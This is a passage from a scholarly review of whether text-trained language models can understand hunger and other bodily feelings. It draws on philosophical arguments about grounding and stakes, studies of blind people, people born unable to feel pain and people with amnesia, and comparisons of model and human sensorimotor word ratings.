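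*Climbing towards NLU* (2020), by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, gives the best-known modern version of the problem. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well, but when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, it can offer only vague praise. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to suggest.

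Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. It is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), each joining an expression *e* to a communicative intent *i*, the purpose for which a speaker uses the expression. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. The intent concerns something outside language, such as getting a window open. A system trained only on expressions never receives the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn the relation. Because a communicative intent is something a speaker wants to achieve, their argument applies directly to messages about wants. When a user mentions not having eaten since yesterday, the model receives the message but not the purpose for which the user sent it.

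Bender and Koller tried the plea about the bear on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Current models give sensible advice. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim, which is about meaning. They can reply that a system might produce good advice from a vast record of what people write about bears. But the octopus's failures no longer support their claim. The octopus learned only from the chat between two islanders, and it may have failed with the bear because it had too little text rather than because it had only text.

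In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill deny that meaning has to start from objects. They point out that people use meaningful words for things that do not exist and for things nobody could point to. They favour the theory that a word gets its meaning from its conceptual role, which is how the mental state it expresses relates to other mental states. Hunger, for example, follows missed meals, ends with eating, makes people short-tempered and may disappear during illness. On this view, a system whose internal states were related in corresponding ways would have at least much of the concept of hunger. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out whether it has such concepts, because its training data and objective cannot settle the question.

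Their reply works better for some words than for others. Gilbert Harman, who also explained meaning by conceptual role, counted a concept's links to perception and action as part of that role. In people, an empty feeling leads to the thought "I'm hungry", and that thought leads them to the fridge. A text-only model has at most the part of the role that lies between perception and action. That part covers nearly all of the role of "Tuesday". It also covers much of the role of "hunger", but not how people usually tell that they are hungry.

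Goldstein and Levinstein, who reject the grounding argument, describe an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues. Li's team trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank. The probe was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Training on text had produced a representation of the board, which the text never showed, and this counts against the idea that a system trained on form can represent only form. But a list of Othello moves completely determines the position on the board, whereas what people write about being hungry doesn't determine the state of their bodies, much less how they feel.

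In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. They argue that only one of them, the link between a representation and the thing it is about, decides whether a model's internal states have meaning of their own. On the theories they use, a state has this link if it carries information about the thing and a selection process favoured it for doing so. In animals, that process could be natural selection. For models, they point to fine-tuning on human preferences, in which people reward answers for being accurate as well as fluent. They think that predicting text can be enough to establish the link in limited domains, and that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

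One argument is that if training rewards a model for inferring from indirect remarks that a user is probably hungry, the internal state it uses to do this could come to represent hunger, even though the model has only encountered hunger through reports. A critic could object that the state tracks talk about hunger instead. Researchers can test this with cases where what people say doesn't match how hungry they are, as when someone jokes "I'm starving" after a large lunch or denies being hungry out of politeness. If a model handles many such cases correctly, including unfamiliar ones, the critic's objection is weaker.

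A model's words might also get their reference from other speakers. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam wrote that he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because other people in his community could tell the difference and he deferred to them. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), suggest that models' words may refer for a similar reason, because the text they learn from has a history that connects its words to things in the world. For example, many of the people who wrote "I'm hungry" were hungry at the time. One objection is that deferring requires an intention to use a word as others do, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Putnam's example also shows that someone can refer to elms without being able to recognize one.

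The concept of hunger may be one of the few that only a being with senses can have. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers considers pure thinkers, beings that can think but have never been able to sense anything. He finds no good reason to think they are impossible, since such a being might, for example, do mathematics. He allows that it may lack certain concepts, such as the concept of how red looks. If Chalmers is right, a model's lack of senses does not show that it understands nothing.

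The grounding argument applies to "coconut" as much as to "hunger", but sensors would help more with "coconut". A camera can show a model a coconut but only the outward signs of hunger. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) accepts that a robot with sensors and limbs could in principle overcome the grounding problem, but he thinks it would still feel nothing because its body lacks the vulnerability of a living one.

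### Nothing at stake

Heylighen starts from the fact that living things have to keep rebuilding themselves. They take in food, make their own parts from it, expel the waste, and die if the process stops. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this self-production autopoiesis. Because this process can fail, some things are good for an organism and others are bad, and Heylighen traces all values to this difference. Animals evolved internal checks that let them correct a mistake before it kills them. A bitter taste, for instance, makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous.

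A language model does not produce its own parts. If its data centre lost power, it would stop without having done anything to prevent it. Heylighen adds that its goals come from users. He concludes that a model has no drive of its own and has nothing that a prompt could threaten or support. He takes feeling to be experiencing a situation as good or bad for oneself, so he also concludes that a model has no feelings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about computation in general, on the grounds that what a computation amounts to depends on an observer, whereas a cell sets its own standard of success by producing itself.

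Heylighen also argues that if a model writes that something makes it anxious, deleting the conversation removes every trace of the upset. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a person with severe amnesia can be upset and later forget it completely. His stronger argument is that nothing is at risk for the model even during the conversation.

In *No, Today’s AI Isn’t Sentient. Here’s How We Know* (TIME, 2024), Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy respond to people who believe that language models have experiences because the models report them. When a person says "I'm hungry", listeners may also hear a stomach rumbling, and they know that the speaker has a body that needs food and has not just finished a five-course meal. With a language model, they have only the words. A model that reports a pain in its left big toe has no toe, and a model that reports hunger has no stomach or blood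 sugar for the report to describe.

This argument is convincing about hunger. Li and Etchemendy then claim that all sensations, including seeing red and falling in love, result from physiological states that a model lacks, and conclude that it cannot be sentient. This broader claim needs more support, because someone who thinks experience depends on how a system processes information will reject it. The argument also doesn't show that a model misunderstands "I'm hungry" when a user writes it.

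The claim that a model has no wants is different from the claim that it cannot understand them. The absence of a drive doesn't by itself establish the first claim, because the action theory of desire doesn't require one. The second claim needs the further premise that understanding a want requires having wants, or at least having had some. A doctor who has just had lunch can understand a hungry patient, so understanding a want doesn't require having it at the time. But the doctor has been hungry before, so the example leaves open whether a system that has never wanted anything could understand wants.

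Some authors move quickly from the absence of feelings or drives to the absence of intelligence. Li and Etchemendy describe sentience as one of the essential characteristics of general intelligence, which would make a system without feelings less intelligent. They offer little argument for this, because their article is about sentience. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) argues that systems without a self-maintaining drive lack natural agency, and that they therefore lack true general intelligence. The second step is trivial if "true" intelligence includes agency by definition, but if it means competence at understanding and solving problems, the step needs evidence from what systems can do.

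In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, discuss models that process images as well as text. They distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the surrounding world, from internal embodiment, which they define as an agent's "persistent modeling" of its own internal state. In animals, this includes interoception and homeostasis. They hold that information from inside the body is more than another input like sight, because an animal must keep its internal conditions within narrow limits to stay alive. They observe that models process the word "hunger" without ever needing anything, and infer that the models' understanding is merely statistical.

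Kadambi and colleagues draw part of their evidence from vision. People easily recognise a human figure from a few dots of light placed on the body. One model mistook a slightly rotated display of this kind for a constellation. Some newer models do better, but small rotations can still confuse them. These failures concern recognising bodies from the outside, and better visual training might fix them. Kadambi and colleagues acknowledge that existing tests measure only external embodiment, so their results don't show that a system without internal embodiment misunderstands hunger.

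They also give the example of a dinner guest who asks, "Where is the salt?" They argue that the question evokes in a human listener a sense of the body and its position, a plan for passing the salt, and an idea of what the speaker wants. They say that models have none of these representations and only label and classify. But recognising that the guest wants the salt passed is different from preparing an arm to pass it. A model can learn to recognise the request from the many written examples of indirect requests, and whether it represents the guest's purpose is an empirical question.

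They also cite a result in which simulated agents trained by reward helped one another only when their regulated internal states were coupled, so that one agent's condition affected the other's. This suggests that coupling can give an agent a motive to help. It doesn't show that an uncoupled agent fails to understand what the other needs, since the agent might understand but have no reason to act. Developers can give a language-model agent such a reason through training or instructions.

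Some philosophers have argued that caring is what makes some facts relevant and others not. John Haugeland argued in *Understanding Natural Language* (1979) that following an ordinary story often requires seeing what matters to its characters, and that computers could not do this in general because nothing matters to them. In a 2026 essay for the MIT Press Reader, David Weinberger draws on Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927) for the related idea that people encounter things in light of what they need and plan to do. An empty jar, for example, can be a cup on one occasion and a flowerpot on another. Weinberger's argument is about consciousness, but the same idea could also be the start of an argument about understanding.

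Heylighen explains why machines have difficulty judging what is relevant. He estimates that a chess player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences. No machine could examine them all, and everyday life offers far more possibilities. An animal avoids the problem because its needs direct its perception mainly towards food and danger. This might seem to show that a system with no needs could never work out which of the countless facts about a user's day are relevant to lunch.

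Heylighen draws the opposite conclusion. The people who wrote the training text had needs, and what they chose to mention reflects them. A model that learns to continue their writing also learns what people in a given situation find relevant. Heylighen is among the firmest in denying that language models want anything, but he credits them with "acquired preferences" and thinks they can take a user's feelings and preferences into account. What a model has learned about relevance would be least reliable in a situation unlike anything people have written about, because the model would have no needs of its own to fall back on. Unfamiliar situations would therefore test Haugeland's premise better than familiar ones.

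Another argument for the premise concerns error. Having a concept means being able to misapply it, which requires a standard of correct use. *From Maps to Metabolism* appeals to the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who argues that such standards arise only in systems that maintain themselves. If he is right, a language model has no concepts at all, of hunger or anything else. Mollo and Millière argue instead that a history of selection sets the standard. If training favoured an internal state because it tracked hungry users, that state is in error when it responds to someone who is full. Training does select among internal states, so the dispute is over whether selection by people for their own purposes can give a state a meaning that belongs to the model.

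Other writers who tie experience to life draw conclusions only about consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* treats intelligence and consciousness as distinct concepts, so having one does not imply having the other. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes a family of theories on which a machine could be conscious only if it had something at stake. On any of these views, a model that does not feel hunger could still predict what hungry people will do.

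### How far each argument reaches

The table shows what a text-trained model would lack, under each of the three senses of understanding hunger, if each argument succeeded. The stakes argument has two rows because its conclusion depends on whether it includes the premise that understanding requires caring.

| Argument | Predicting and explaining | Having and using the concept | Knowing what it feels like |
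|---|---|---|---|
| Experience (Jackson) | Nothing; Mary predicts well before she sees red | Only a concept that requires the experience, if there are such concepts | The model lacks this |
| Grounding (Harnad, Bender and Koller) | Possibly reliable prediction in situations unlike those in its text | The model lacks this, for "coconut" as well as "hunger" | The model cannot learn this from words |
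| Stakes, without the extra premise (Heylighen) | Nothing | Nothing | The model lacks this, if knowing a feeling requires having had it |
| Stakes, with the extra premise (Haugeland) | Prediction wherever its text is no guide to what matters | The model lacks this, at least in part | The model lacks this, if knowing a feeling requires having had it |

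## People who lack a feeling and still speak of it

Jackson's Mary is imaginary, but some real people have to learn about a sensation from others. People born blind talk about colour, and people born unable to feel pain talk about pain. If understanding a feeling requires having had it, these people should make mistakes that others don't. Researchers have found such mistakes in some tasks but not in others.

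### Colour without sight

Blind people know more about colour than John Locke expected. He thought that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be a texture. Landau and Gleitman (1985) studied a blind four-year-old, Kelli, who already knew that colours belong to physical objects and that only the eyes can detect them. Blind adults know that red is more like orange than like blue. Bedny et al. (2019) found that they also know that peeking is brief and staring is prolonged, and that a blaze is more intense than a glow.

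Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, looked for the limits of what blind people know about appearance. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print. Participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, and correlated the two groups' results, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants made piles of white, pink and black animals, among other colours, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

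This is odd, because colour is the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles with one or two words, mostly the same ones, whereas their labels for shape were long and varied. If blind people learned what animals look like by memorising descriptions, they would know colour best. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is.

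The blind participants' answers fit this explanation. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, 70 per cent of sighted participants chose the wolf, while 63 per cent of blind participants chose the gorilla, the only primate. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

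An animal's colour is hard to infer because the kind of animal barely predicts it. Polar bears, swans and sheep, for example, are all white. A blind person therefore has to be told the colour, but Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals*, argue that what sighted people say is little help in learning animals' typical colours. One likely reason is that speakers seldom mention what they expect everyone to know. Kim and colleagues also could not rule out an explanation going back to Locke, that a sighted person can attach the word "white" to a memory of white, while a blind person can only link it to the words "polar bear".

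A later study from the same laboratory found a similar split between isolated facts and explanations. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes how researchers asked 20 blind and 19 sighted people for the common colours of 54 objects. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to match in colour, and two books not to. They made the same kind of judgement about invented objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem used for power, which neither group could have heard of before. Their explanations were also similar. About half of each group explained the colours of things like stop signs by convention, and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

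Blind people therefore know colour facts best when they can work them out from causes and purposes, and least well when they can't infer them from anything else they know. Someone who had never felt hunger could likewise work out much of what matters about it, such as what brings it on and what ends it. They would probably have to read that hunger pangs come and go in waves, because that is harder to deduce. A language model is less likely to miss such a fact than a blind person is to miss the colour of bananas, because it learns from far more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

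### How much of this the text contains

Some links between colours and other qualities, such as red and heat, seem to come from seeing. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan (2021), in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?*, tested whether ordinary text also contains these links. They reanalysed data from 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, who had rated nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot, calm to angry and unripe to ripe.

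The text measure relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers (300 per word here) that a program assigns so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Subtracting the list for "cold" from the list for "hot" gives a direction that runs from cold to hot. The position of blue on that scale is then

cos(**hot** − **cold**, **blue**),

the cosine of the angle between this direction and the list for "blue". A higher value means that writers use "blue" more like "hot" than like "cold". The program never receives a colour or a temperature.

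When the researchers used embeddings trained on fiction, a rise of one standard deviation in the text measure went with a rise of 0.68 standard deviations in sighted people's ratings and 0.46 in blind people's. These figures fell only a little, to 0.58 and 0.37, after the researchers allowed for obvious associations such as green with unripe. Fiction predicted the ratings better than a much larger collection of web pages did, perhaps because novelists often have characters turn blue with cold or red with anger.

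To find where the associations came from, van Paridon and colleagues removed sentences from the fiction and trained the program again. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and one of the adjectives made no meaningful difference. They had also asked 100 students to name things that fit both a colour and an adjective, such as something red and fast. Removing the sentences that contained any of the resulting 242 words sharply weakened the associations. So a program can learn to connect "yellow" with "ripe" from sentences about bananas, even if no sentence says that yellow things are ripe. In the same way, a model could learn that hunger makes people irritable from scenes in which someone skips lunch and then snaps at a colleague.

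The study shows that the text contains the information, but not that blind people learned it by tracking word use. Blind participants also agreed with one another less than sighted participants did. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018), Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found a similar partial match. People blind from an early age judged red to be heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did.

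In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 adults blind from birth, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book, which benefits from being colourful, and an instruction manual, which doesn't. Blind adults, sighted adults and GPT-4 all assigned more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Individual blind participants' estimates correlated at 0.59 on average with those of a sighted comparison group, while GPT-4's correlated at about 0.5 with those of blind and sighted people alike.

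When asked the finer question of how much the two objects in a pair differed, GPT-4 agreed fairly well with blind participants (0.6) but not reliably with sighted ones (0.23). One would expect this if sighted people partly remember the books they have owned, while blind people and the model rely on what they have learned through language. A blind participant reasoned that a manual would need one colour so that people could find it among other booklets, whereas GPT-4 justified its estimate for the manual by citing "most I've seen", though it had seen none. It had learned both the answer and how sighted people justify such an answer. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may match people's estimates more closely, but their claims to have seen something would be no better evidence of sight.

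Blind people might be translating colours into their other senses, like the man in Locke's story who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. If so, their success would be weak evidence of what language can do alone. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-scanning experiment in which participants judged how similar colour words were. The similarities showed up in the visual cortex of sighted people and in language-related regions of blind people. This counts against the idea that blind people translate colours into other senses, though the location of brain activity is indirect evidence of how someone is thinking.

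### Pain that a person has never felt

Pain is a closer comparison with hunger than colour is, because pain pushes people to act. A few people are born unable to feel pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. They can burn a hand or walk on a broken foot without feeling that anything is wrong. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger, Prkachin and Willer tested how 12 people with this condition judge pain in others.

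In one task, participants read or heard descriptions of painful situations and rated how much each would hurt. People who had never felt pain gave ratings similar to those of the comparison group. They also recognised pain in photographs of faces about as readily. In a third task, participants watched video clips of people getting hurt but could not see or hear the victims' reactions. Those who had never felt pain gave significantly lower ratings than the comparison group, differed more from one another, and reported less aversion to what they saw.

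These results suggest that people who have never felt pain can learn from others how much a described injury hurts, and can recognize pain in a face. They made their mistakes when they had to judge an injury from the event alone. Most people watching a finger get caught in a door can draw on their own past injuries, but someone who has never felt pain has to rely on general knowledge, which may come to mind less readily when nobody in the clip screams.

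Participants with the condition who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy judged others' pain to be worse, both from faces and from the silent clips. The comparison group showed no such relationship. Danziger and colleagues suggest that people who cannot draw on their own pain can make up for it with empathy. That is plausible, but with 12 people the size of the effect is uncertain. It is also unclear whether empathy caused the higher ratings, since years of paying attention to other people's pain might increase both empathy scores and knowledge of pain.

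In 2009 Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron followed up with brain scans in *Can we share a pain we never felt?* According to the review *Walking a fine line*, watching others in pain activated the anterior mid-cingulate cortex and the anterior insula both in people with the condition and in the comparison group. Some theorists had taken this activity to be a replay of the observer's own pain, because both regions also respond when people are in pain themselves. But people who have never felt pain have none to replay, so the activity must reflect something more general, such as distress or alarm. In this group, empathy scores also correlated with activity in other regions near the middle of the brain, including the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

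The paper *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* also suggests that thinking about another person's experience can be enough to cause distress, because people born without a limb can be distressed when someone else injures the limb they never had. But distress is a feeling. People who cannot feel pain can still be frightened, disgusted or heartbroken, and they know what it is to want something to stop. When they read about a burn, they can combine those feelings with what they have heard about pain. Their normal ratings of described injuries therefore don't show that words alone would have been enough to produce those ratings.

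A language model's input resembles the written task more than the silent clips, because someone has usually described the situation in words. But users often leave out how they feel. The message "Dropped a cast-iron pan on my foot, please move my two o'clock" describes an injury but gives no sign of pain, so a model has to infer the pain from the event. The results from the silent clips suggest using messages like this to test whether a model underestimates pain. A model that responds well only when the user writes "ouch" may be relying on the reaction.

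### Hunger and memory loss

A few patients with brain damage have an unusual sense of hunger. The best known is H.M., whose surgeon removed tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy when he was about 27. Afterwards he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. His caregivers noticed that he rarely mentioned being hungry, thirsty or in pain.

Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985), in *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*, tested whether this reflected a difference in what H.M. felt. When he was 54, they measured his perception of painful heat and asked him to rate his hunger and thirst before and after meals. In *Permanent Present Tense* (2013), Corkin recalled that he tended to rate his hunger at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, whether or not he had just eaten. Once, staff gave him a second full dinner shortly after the first, and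 he ate everything except the salad.

Memory loss could explain this without any change in the signals from his body. As Matthen pointed out, people get hungrier when they believe they ate little at the last meal, so ordinary hunger depends partly on memory. Someone who cannot remember the last meal, or how they felt an hour ago, may have no basis for saying they are fuller now. Hebben and colleagues therefore compared H.M. with five other people with severe amnesia, and concluded that his memory loss did not account for his difficulty. They attributed it to the surgical removal of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, on both sides. The comparison makes the memory explanation less likely, but H.M. was one man with damage to several structures, so it cannot show which of them was responsible.

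In *What causes humans to begin and end a meal?* (1998), Rozin, Dow and colleagues repeatedly offered lunch to two men with severe amnesia. On three separate days, each man ate a second lunch offered 10 to 30 minutes after the first, and usually started a third. Two people with normal memory turned down the second lunch.

Forgetting that they had eaten may not be the only reason the men ate again. The damage that caused their amnesia might also have weakened their sense of fullness, or their ability to use it. In *Sensory-specific satiety is intact in amnesics who eat multiple meals*, Higgs, Williamson and colleagues (2008) found that patients who would eat several meals in a row still lost their liking for a food they had just eaten, as other people do. So at least one effect of eating on appetite survives without any memory of the meal. The patients may still have had trouble using other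 signals from the body.

These patients also had years of ordinary hunger before they lost their memories, and they learned the word "hungry" as everyone else does, so their cases can't show whether someone who had never been hungry could learn what the word means. Their cases suggest that the feeling of fullness is a weaker guide than people tend to assume, and that a person who refuses a second lunch may be relying partly on remembering the first. An agent without a stomach can still have that information. If its notes record that the user ate at noon, it can use them to help judge whether the user will want lunch at half past twelve.

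### People who are not hungry at the moment

People can misjudge hunger even though nearly everyone has felt it. A doctor who understands a patient's hunger may still misjudge its strength just after lunch. People who are calm, full or rested tend to underestimate how much a drive will affect them, and people who are feeling a drive strongly tend to overestimate how long it will influence them. The economist George Loewenstein calls this the hot-cold empathy gap.

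In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Read and van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a healthy or an unhealthy snack to be delivered a week later. Some workers expected the snack late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry, and others expected it straight after lunch. The researchers also asked some workers to choose while hungry and others just after eating. The table shows how many chose the unhealthy snack.

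| | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives after lunch |
|---|---|---|
| Chose while hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Chose after lunch | 56% | 26% |

The workers knew something about hunger, since even those who had just eaten chose more unhealthy snacks for the late afternoon than for after lunch. But their present state also affected their choices. Both groups in the first column were choosing for the same hour of the day, so their choices should have been about the same if both had predicted their future hunger correctly. When the researchers returned a week later and let the workers change their minds, many who had picked something healthy switched.

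Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin put this pattern into a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). Let *u*(*c*, *s*) be the value that a person in state *s* gets from consuming *c*. Someone who is now in state *s*′ and tries to predict that value arrives at

*ũ*(*c*, *s* | *s*′) = (1 − *α*) *u*(*c*, *s*) + *α* *u*(*c*, *s*′),

where *α* lies between 0 and 1. If *α* is 0, the prediction is correct, and if *α* is 1, the person assumes that they will feel exactly as they do now. Suppose a bag of crisps is worth 10 to someone when hungry and 4 when full. With *α* at one half, that person will predict after lunch that the crisps will be worth 7 to them at five o'clock, which is too low.

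People make the same mistake about others. In *Social Projection of Transient Drive States* (2003), Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water. About nine in ten of those who had just exercised thought thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger, compared with about six in ten of those who had not yet exercised. Both groups were judging the same situation, but the people who had exercised were thirstier.

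Even very recent experience may not help much. Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein (2011), in *What Constitutes Torture?*, asked people how painful it would be to be kept in the cold. People who had an arm in ice water while answering expected more pain than people who did not. A third group, who had taken their arms out of the ice water about ten minutes earlier, gave much the same judgements as people who had not been cold.

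So having felt a drive is not enough to judge its strength, and the people who judge it best may be those who are feeling it now. This weakens the argument that language models must misjudge hunger because they cannot remember it, since people who remember hunger misjudge it too. A model also has no hunger or fullness of its own to project onto a user, which removes one source of the error. But it learned from people who make this error. Someone who writes a diet plan after a large breakfast may promise to have only soup for dinner, and a model that learns from many such plans could become too optimistic as well. The training text also contains accounts by people who abandoned such plans by dinnertime, so experiments are needed to find out whether a model shares the bias.

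### How far the comparison goes

All of these people have bodies and other feelings to reason from. People born blind can touch a horse and feel the heat of a fire. People who cannot feel pain still get hungry and tired, and can fear injury. H.M. had been hungry thousands of times before his operation. Most of these people, like Hume's viewer with the missing shade of blue, have related experiences to start from, whereas a language model has none.

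The colour results are the best human evidence that language can convey facts about a sensation to someone who has never had it, because nothing that a person can touch or hear closely resembles red. Pain is more like hunger, since it makes people want something and red doesn't. But pain is also easier to understand through other feelings, because anyone who has been thirsty or frightened already knows what it is like to want a bad state to end.

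When people who lack a sensation fail to learn something about it, a language model won't necessarily fail too. A blind person who doesn't know the colour of bananas may never have heard anyone mention it, while a model has probably processed the fact thousands of times. The ideal comparison would also be an adult who had learned to talk without ever feeling hunger, thirst, pain, fatigue or any other sensation. No such person is known, so researchers who want to know how much text can teach on its own have to test language models directly.

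## Word-rating studies: how much bodily feeling is recoverable from text

Psychologists measure how closely a word is tied to bodily experience by asking people to rate it. A rater who sees the word "hungry" scores how much they experience being hungry by sight, hearing, touch, taste and smell, and through sensations inside the body, from 0 for "not at all" to 5 for "greatly". In a separate task, raters score how much they experience what a word refers to by moving the hands and arms, the feet and legs, the torso, the mouth or the rest of the head. Researchers can give a language model the same words and scales and compare its ratings with people's.

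Psychologists call the average ratings sensorimotor norms. The largest English set is the Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, which cover 39,707 concepts. Wingfield and Connell (2022) report in *Sensorimotor distance* that 3,500 native speakers supplied 12.3 million ratings. The averages are reliable, with consistency scores between 0.85 and 0.96 out of a maximum of 1.

"Hungry" is one of five words, along with "account", "breath", "echo" and "liquid", that open every list in these norms' sensory task to give raters clear examples. The researchers presumably chose it as a clear case of something people feel inside the body.

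The inner-body scale also measures many sensations besides hunger and thirst. Barca, Diana and colleagues (2026), in *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge*, cite an analysis of more than 32,000 words that found that inner sensation matters a great deal to how people experience abstract concepts. A rater gives a single number for the stomach, the heart and the breath together. "Thirsty" could therefore score well above zero because of a dry throat, and "hope" because of a tight chest, and the scores alone would not show which word names a drive.

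Barca and colleagues also stress that these ratings measure what people know about a word's meaning, not how well they sense their own bodies. They measured bodily sensing separately, by having 40 women count their heartbeats without taking their pulse and comparing the counts with an electrical recording of the heart. Someone who has just had lunch can still give "hungry" a 5. A model that also answers 5 reproduces what people typically report about hunger, but this isn't evidence that it feels hungry or that it will take food into account when a user mentions a meeting that runs until three.

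### Senses, movement and the inner body

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from four 2023 models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The human ratings for the senses and movement came from the Lancaster norms. Those for qualities not tied to a particular sense or body part, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, came from the Glasgow Norms, which were collected from 829 people.

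At first the models responded to the Lancaster questions with statements that they had no body, so the researchers changed "to what extent do you experience" to "to what extent do human beings experience". The results therefore reflect the models' information about people and are not claims that the models experience anything themselves.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports how closely the two OpenAI models' rankings of the words correlated with people's. GPT-4's median correlation was 0.77 for the Glasgow qualities and 0.57 for the senses and movement. GPT-3.5's medians were 0.64 and 0.35.

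People also disagree with one another, so the 2025 study compared each model with individual raters and used pairs of raters as the benchmark. It measured the gap as

*d* = (*r̄*ₚₚ − *r̄*ₘₚ) / *s*,

where *r̄*ₚₚ is the average correlation between two people, *r̄*ₘₚ is the average correlation between the model and a person, and *s* is the typical spread of those correlations. If *d* is zero, the model agrees with a person as well as another person would. A positive *d* means that it agrees less well, and a negative *d* that it agrees better.

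| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 1.11 | 3.44 | 4.16 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Inside the body | 1.84 | 0.11 | 3.46 | 4.06 |
| Hands and arms | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
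| Feet and legs | 1.11 | 0.18 | 2.28 | 2.16 |
| Torso | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.49 | 1.88 |
| Mouth and throat | 1.82 | 0.27 | 1.68 | 2.53 |
| Rest of the head | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

Xu and colleagues found that a model did about as well as another person in 16 of 28 comparisons for the non-sensory Glasgow qualities, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. They conclude that agreement is highest for the non-sensory qualities, lower for the senses and lowest for movement.

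Models clearly do worse on the senses than on non-sensory qualities, but it is less clear that they do worse still on movement. For every model except GPT-4, the gaps in the table are on average smaller for movement than for the senses, and for GPT-4 they are about the same. This may be partly because people agree less about movement. In new ratings collected for *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Trott and Bergen, 2026), an individual's scores correlated with everyone else's at about 0.64 for the senses but only 0.47 for movement. Xu and colleagues also compared which words each model and each person treated as similar overall. On that test, the OpenAI models did worst on movement, while the Google models did equally badly on movement and the senses.

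Each model's gap on the inner-body scale is close to its average gap across all six senses, which is large for GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Gemini and near zero for GPT-4. This suggests that inner sensations are not especially hard to learn about without a body, because otherwise the gap should be larger on that scale. GPT-4 lacks a body just as GPT-3.5 does, yet its ratings agreed with a person's about as well as another person's would.

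Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 partly because its training included images. The gains were largest on the scales most closely related to sight in people's ratings, and that relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the gains. It accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the gains of Gemini, which also trained on images, over the text-only PaLM 2.

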